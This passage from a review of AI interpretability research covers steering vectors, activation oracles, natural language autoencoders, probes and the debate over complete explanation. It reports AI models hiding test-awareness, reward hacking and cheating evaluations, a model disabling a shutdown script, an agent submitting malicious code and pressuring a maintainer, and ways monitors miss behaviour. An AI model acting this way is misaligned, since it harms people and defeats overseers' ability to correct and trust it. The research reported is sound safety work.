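They found that finetuning reuses functions neurons had learned in pretraining, and they built auditing methods that find the finetuned behaviour from the weights. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The auditing methods compare the model with a copy from before the finetuning, so they can't help with a behaviour learned in pretraining or a model whose developer hasn't released the earlier version.

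Planted behaviours differ from accidental ones in ways that could make an audit easier or harder. The Haiku model had learned from documents that named and described its objective, whereas nobody writes such documents about an accidental fault. Auditors in these games also know there is something to find, but in a real audit the model may be harmless. A method that always reports a hidden objective would do well in the games and be useless in practice. On the other hand, the designers trained these models not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault might not try to hide it. Results on planted behaviours are therefore a fair way to compare methods, but a poor estimate of how often the methods would work on accidental ones.

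### Suppressing awareness of testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran alignment tests that put the model in situations where it could misbehave and measured how often it did. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda attributes the drop to the model realising when it was in a test. A model's good behaviour in a test it recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

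Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness with a steering vector made from two contrasting prompts, roughly like this:

v = activations on a prompt about a test − activations on a similar prompt without one

Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations while the model runs pushes the model away from whatever distinguishes the two prompts. Measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% when the vector was subtracted.

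This took very little understanding of the mechanism. The researchers needed only a direction associated with the idea of a test, and a way to check that weakening it changed the model's behaviour. They didn't need to know which cues Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise a test, which components combined those cues, or how the result influenced its choices.

The result showed that the 0% was misleading, but 8% isn't necessarily the rate at which the model would misbehave outside a test. If the vector removed only part of the awareness, the true rate could be higher. The vector might also have affected something else that differed between the prompts, such as the model's caution, in which case the true rate could be lower. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to know more about what the vector changes.

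### Activation oracles

A researcher uses a steering vector to test one idea they already have. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle takes the activations and a question in ordinary language as input, and writes an answer. In one demonstration, the model under investigation was playing a game in which it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed the aim of the game and the secret word.

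The standard training data has three parts, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes:

1. Questions about conversations in which the researchers know the answer because they gave the model an instruction. For example, they tell a model to build a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, record activations later in the conversation, and ask how the assistant is engaging the user.
2. A set of classification tasks with yes-or-no answers.
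3. Ordinary web text, for which the oracle has to predict the words before or after the activations it receives.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on problems far from this training data. Even oracles with narrow training often generalised well, and more varied training consistently improved them. Because the input is a vector and the question can be about anything, researchers don't have to build a new dataset or find a circuit for each question. But an oracle will give some answer to every question, even when the activations don't contain the information needed to answer it.

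An oracle's answer can even be right for the wrong reason. If an oracle can infer from the activations that a user asked how to pick a lock, it could guess that the model had safety concerns, as a person reading the conversation might, without detecting any such concern in the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* identifies this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It suggests improving them with better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text the model itself wrote, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task for the third part of the training.

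Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found further problems in oracles they trained themselves. Rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by 10%. When asked about a model that had deliberately given a poor answer about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently replied with an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. The researchers trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

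### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted descriptions of activations that didn't depend on researchers knowing the right answers or asking the right questions. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it represents each activation as a passage of text rather than a list of dictionary entries. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and each training step works like this:

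1. Take an activation vector h from one layer of the model under study.
2. Have the verbalizer write several possible descriptions of h, each less than 500 tokens long.
3. Have the reconstructor read only the description and produce a vector ĥ.
4. Measure the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

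This procedure does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Both models begin as copies of the model under study, and without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty during later training keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable text. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept, however, that the summaries also introduce unknown biases.

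After this preparation, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training they explained 60% to 80%. The descriptions also became more informative on tests where the researchers knew some of what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

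An NLA can describe any activation from the layer it was trained on without a hint about what to look for. If a researcher asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted therefore provides stronger evidence than the oracle's answer.

### Detecting invented claims

The NLA's descriptions contain many false statements. For example, its description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Researchers can easily catch errors like this because they have the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the original passages. False claims were common, and further training didn't make them much rarer.

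They found three signs that a claim is more likely to be true:

- It concerns a general theme rather than a name, a quotation or another detail.
- It recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.
- Deleting it from the description makes the reconstruction worse.

The deletion test works on average but is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. The researchers also checked whether the two models had developed a private code, hiding information in the wording that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

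All three signs come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. The signs might not work as well for claims about what the model suspects or intends, which can't be checked in the same way. For example, an NLA could produce the same wrong claim about a model's motives at ten tokens in a row.

Interventions give more direct evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, using Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to mention a mouse, with matching changes such as "cheese" for "carrot", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the second line ended in a suitable new rhyme, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other endings were incoherent.

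The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random vectors had less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

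### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried NLAs on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. As the investigator, they used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the original study. To succeed, the agent had to do more than list the model's odd habits; it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. They trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the synthetic documents.

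| Training data the agent could search | Adding the NLA | Adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the objective | No reliable improvement |
| Everything | Raised the success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, with the synthetic documents | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In the last condition, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than agents with all the data, who tended to assume that the problem came from the later training and searched there. In a typical success without any data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found the behaviour described there as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

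This is the clearest case so far of an interpretability tool finding a hidden objective that earlier tools hadn't reliably found without the training data. But the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. More importantly, the verbalizer began as a copy of the suspect model, so its own weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents. It might have been repeating that knowledge instead of reading it from the activations, and the researchers do describe the training as drawing out the model's latent knowledge. However, an NLA trained on a later layer named individual habits without mentioning reward models, which suggests that the activations mattered too.

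The audit also suited the NLA, because the objective had a name and a description in ordinary English, and an NLA is good at producing that kind of phrase. An objective that a model learned by accident might not have a name for the NLA to produce.

### Unplanned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs on faults nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, Russian appeared in the NLA's descriptions long before the answer began, and before the user mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each answered in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly included the language the model would later use and hardly any others.

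This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The NLA helped them form the hypothesis, and they could confirm it without tracing how the model turned subtle cues about a user into an answer in Russian.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends with 91" active while the model read the problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy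 rather than planned to deceive.

The researchers also measured how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any of them mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of responses in ordinary coding sessions, and those came from conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.

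No one can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It went up when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and down when they steered it away. Rewriting questions to sound like real requests left the measure unchanged or lowered it. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate the percentage of responses in which the model believed it was being tested. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more responses than the NLA flagged, apparently because few of the randomly chosen tokens came from the passage where it voiced that suspicion.

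Although these are selected examples, they show NLAs helping with faults that arose by accident, which the audits of planted behaviours couldn't.

### Monitors and incident investigations

Reading activations has become more urgent for developers as reading a model's written reasoning has become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text could therefore miss more of what a model is doing.

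Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey thinks these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An NLA is also expensive to run, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anyone who uses an NLA on long tasks therefore has to choose which tokens to read, and the blackmail test showed that a random choice can miss the important ones.

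A probe is a simple classifier that detects one thing in a model's activations, and it takes much less compute than an NLA. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Its motivating example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time. But a probe covers only the behaviour its designers had in mind, so it lacks the breadth of an NLA.

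Anthropic's interpretability team also investigates incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of its situation influenced it. One investigation concerned a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't reduce the attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Replays like this can test whether a detail affects the model's behaviour without access to activations, though reading activations may suggest which details to change.

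### Answers without mechanisms

Oracles and NLAs come closer than any circuit method to letting researchers ask about any behaviour, but they do so by leaving out the mechanism. In the rhyming example, the NLA didn't show which earlier features produced the plan to end on "rabbit", or how that plan influenced the words before the rhyme. The attribution graph for Haiku partly traced both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses. An NLA might indicate that a line of text is almost full, but it wouldn't reveal the curve Haiku uses to count characters.

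The answers are also less certain. A verbalizer is a large network that nobody has explained, and it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It may also miss information that is there, if the model can't express it in words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it. So if an NLA never mentions a hidden trigger, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

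Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes a way to make such answers easier to check. Transluce, the research organisation where he works, plans to train an assistant that turns each question about a model into a short computer program. For example, to test whether a model sandbags (deliberately underperforms in tests), the program generates 20 tasks of a given kind, runs the model on each with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, and has another model rate the answers from 0 to 10. If the labelled answers score more than 1.5 points lower on average, the program reports sandbagging. The assistant predicts which kinds of task will give that result, and a person can run the program to check the prediction.

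Programs can also read activations or change them, and running them produces training data with known answers. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that any well-defined question about a model can be written as such a program. An advantage over a description that can't be checked is that a person can run the program instead of trusting the assistant. They still have to trust that the program measures the right thing, since a gap of 1.5 points might mean only that the label distracted the model. If a search finds nothing, the model may never sandbag, or the assistant may have looked in the wrong place.

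## Whether complete explanation should remain the goal

Anthropic's researchers found out why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian without tracing how the model produced the Russian. Successes like this have led some researchers to doubt that anyone needs complete explanations. Researchers disagree about what interpretability is for. They also disagree about facts, such as whether people could fully explain a large network, and do it before such networks become dangerous.

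The field is small enough that a few teams' choices matter. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on this kind of explanation. Two of the best-known teams have moved away from complete explanation, Google DeepMind's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026.

### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

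Neel Nanda and seven colleagues gave their reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including their own, had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still had large errors, self-repair made ablations hard to interpret, and building interpretable models showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable models. The behaviours they most wanted to explain now involved long written reasoning and tool use, which most existing methods handle badly.

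The team suspects that a network has some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think past successes came from the legible part. This fits ARC's experience with the 432-parameter network, where five neurons made sense and most of the other 11 didn't. They are willing to ignore the messy part, or to limit how much it could matter, and accept an incomplete explanation.

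The team now measures progress with proxy tasks. A researcher picks a distant goal, such as finding hidden aims in powerful future systems, and then a task on today's models that stands in for it, such as finding an aim that colleagues have planted. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researcher that the distant goal is closer. The team thinks the proxy it pursued for much of 2024, the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, fails this test.

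Nanda and his colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer when a warning appeared that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before the model had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers explained this behaviour without examining the model's activations. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. But the explanation didn't cover every model, as the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

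*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls complete explanation one bet among several and proposes judging it, like any other approach, by its results on tasks. It doesn't ask everyone to stop reverse-engineering. The team replies "Maybe?" to the objection that this is giving up. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on its larger aim of making sure AGI (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) turns out well.

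### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says the company needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour in current models, to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will affect future behaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better.

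Another of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. This limits how widely the lesson of the shutdown experiment applies, because the experiment depended on Gemini's written reasoning revealing its confusion. Developers may have to rely more on activations, but may still not need a complete explanation. A monitor that reliably detects when a model is planning something harmful can be useful even if nobody knows how the model made the plan.

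The team is keeping some of its longer-term research. Lindsey lists basic science on how models think and generalise, including descriptions at different levels of abstraction. So the team still wants to understand models, but no longer treats breaking them into components as the main way to do it.

### What proxy tasks reward

Researchers can change a model's behaviour without understanding it. Anthropic used a steering vector to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 act less as if it were in a test, but researchers learned little from this about how the model recognises tests. It is also possible that a correct account of how a model plans a rhyme would not improve any safety measure.

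Critics of proxy tasks worry that researchers who use them will end up rewarding only changes in behaviour. Suppose two teams try to reduce deception, one by studying activations for months and the other by rewriting the prompt. If the new prompt works slightly better, the first team's project looks like a failure, even if that team learned how the deception arises. If projects were repeatedly judged this way, the ones that survived would be those that raised scores. Natural language autoencoders have weaknesses both as explanations, because they reveal no mechanism, and as practical tools, because their false statements could mislead a monitor.

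The Google DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding, because it can check a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong. For example, some of its members had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. The team prefers tests like this, whose results make sense without interpretability's own concepts. An active feature with a plausible label is weaker evidence than a vector that changes how often a model attempts blackmail.

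This reply shows that tasks can measure some understanding, but a prediction can succeed even when the understanding is shallow. Removing the refusal direction shows that refusals depend on it, but doesn't show how the model decides which requests are harmful. Researchers who had to pass only that test would have no reason to investigate further. The team warns against relying too much on one measure. A lie detector that recognised only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a badly designed benchmark and still miss every lie told without such an admission.

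Proxy tasks may also discourage open-ended research. The team aims to limit exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm the findings. It concedes that this might sacrifice some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. Lindsey's group uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction that seemed to represent a chat model's usual persona. That gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. But Lindsey's group has early access to new models, so it is more likely than most to find something interesting by exploring.

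### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao replied to Google DeepMind's team four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI. He first compares interpretability to debugging software. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values, but each attempt reveals only a little. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model may give identical answers whether it wants to be helpful or is only pretending to.

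His second argument is that understanding is more likely to remain useful as models change. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works can't tell what will break it again. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it will fail on a new kind of model. This was one of the field's original hopes. As testingthewaters points out, Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that reverse-engineering might help people anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet.

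Evidence from other models only partly supports this argument. Ideas such as the induction head have been useful across many models, but the details of a circuit often change between model families. The Google DeepMind team says that it is hard to know in advance what will transfer, and that much existing interpretability work doesn't. It also holds projects on tiny models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because those models' quirks may not occur in the most capable models. Gao, by contrast, expects researchers to learn from small models how to explain larger ones.

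Gao and the Google DeepMind team also disagree about partial progress. After its experience with reconstruction error, the Google DeepMind team wants results on tasks rather than better scores on measures like that one. Gao's stricter tests are more informative than reconstruction error, but he would still need to show that a higher score makes an explanation more useful even when the score is below 100%.

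### More detail than a person can hold

A commenter on Gao's post argued that people can't fully understand a model, because it takes in much of the world's detail and nobody could hold all of that in mind. The commenter added that looking up only the relevant parts can't give certainty, and asked why the work should be called ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods. The commenter supports most of this research, and objects mainly to promising something that is probably impossible.

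Another commenter defended the goal without claiming that one person could know everything. Many practical methods find a warning sign and try to remove it. If developers train a model until a deception detector stops responding, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses. Someone who understood the cause could correct it directly, and it might be harder for the model to hide from that kind of understanding. Another reader added that, in the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts so that an overseer couldn't read them.

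This defence gives a reason to keep improving explanations even if they never become complete, but it depends on having enough time. The second commenter thinks a research programme is promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of work by AI systems. The Google DeepMind team also wants results within about ten years, but gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. The team could therefore consider a programme too slow even if the commenter finds it promising.

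### How far away complete explanation is

In January 2026, ARC wrote that ambitious researchers had put too little work into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partly understanding very complex ones. It thinks one likely cause is confusion about what counts as an explanation. ARC argues that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters should become easy before people can fully understand models with billions. Failure on the small models would at least show how hard the larger problem is.

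Nick Cammarata is much more hopeful. In an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, with AI agents running large numbers of experiments, without training a second network to untangle the first. If he is right, the errors in sparse autoencoders are a much weaker reason to abandon complete explanation. He says his improved version of the image model InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible.

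*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports several sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

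Hilton's 0.01% figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, because the two measure different things. Cammarata asks whether a person can recognise what a neuron does, while ARC wants an explanation that predicts how well the whole model performs. A researcher could label every neuron and still lack such an explanation, especially since inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons for each token. Neurons with one main function would make it easier to start explaining a network, but they wouldn't solve self-repair or explain an agent's long interactions with its tools.

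Companies are paying attention to the dispute. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, where Cammarata works, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### Letting AI systems do the explaining

Complete explanation of large models depends on automation, because they have too many features for people to check by hand. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. If each took a researcher one day to check, 150 researchers working 250 days a year would need 800 years.

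AI agents already do some interpretability work. Goodfire's agents described neurons, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents used a natural language autoencoder to find a hidden objective. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. Agents can also repeat an experiment thousands of times, which few people would do.

Developers would ideally give the job to a weaker model that they trust more than the one under study. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argued in November 2026 that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds, models converge on a shared representation of reality. The evidence for this is still limited. Even within the Gemma family, translating steering vectors from a smaller model to a larger one had mixed results. The autoencoder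 that found the hidden objective began as a copy of the suspect model, so its success doesn't show that a weaker model could have done the same.

Agents also make mistakes that are hard to notice. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble distinguishing features that look alike, though more information helped. An agent can sound convincing while repeating a published answer, as GPT-5 did with the indirect-object circuit.

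Testing many explanations creates another problem, the one behind the dead salmon result that Méloux and colleagues describe: with enough comparisons, some succeed by chance. As an invented example, suppose agents propose 10,000 explanations, of which 500 are right. A test accepts 90% of the right ones and only 1% of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 500 | 9,500 |
| Accepted by one test | 450 | 95 |
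| Accepted by a second, independent test | 405 | about 1 |

About one in six explanations that pass one test is wrong, even though the test sounds very accurate. A second test removes nearly all of these mistakes, but only if it doesn't fail in the same cases as the first. For example, if both tests used the same misleading kind of ablation, the wrong explanations could pass both.

Automation is therefore most promising when explanations are easier to check than to find. People can run an intervention that an agent proposes, or compare a predicted error rate with a measured one, but they have no equally simple way to check a claim that a model will never deceive anyone.

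### What the explanations are for

Researchers who agreed on all these facts could still choose different goals. Someone who wants to repair a model needs to find the cause of the fault and confirm that the repair works. A scientist may want general principles about intelligence, whether or not they help with any current model. ARC, which wants accurate estimates and doesn't require a readable explanation, describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". An explanation that only another machine can use would not serve someone whose goal is for people to understand AI.

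One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that asking how research will pay off steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for instance, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The commenter wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance whether a safety method would work.

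Another commenter replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements. Monitoring a model's reasoning, for example, could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would be enough. The first commenter accepted that such work might reduce the risk, but didn't want to rely on getting lucky. The two also disagreed about how often practical work helps. But even people who agreed on that could disagree about whether a developer should go ahead without knowing that its safety methods will work.
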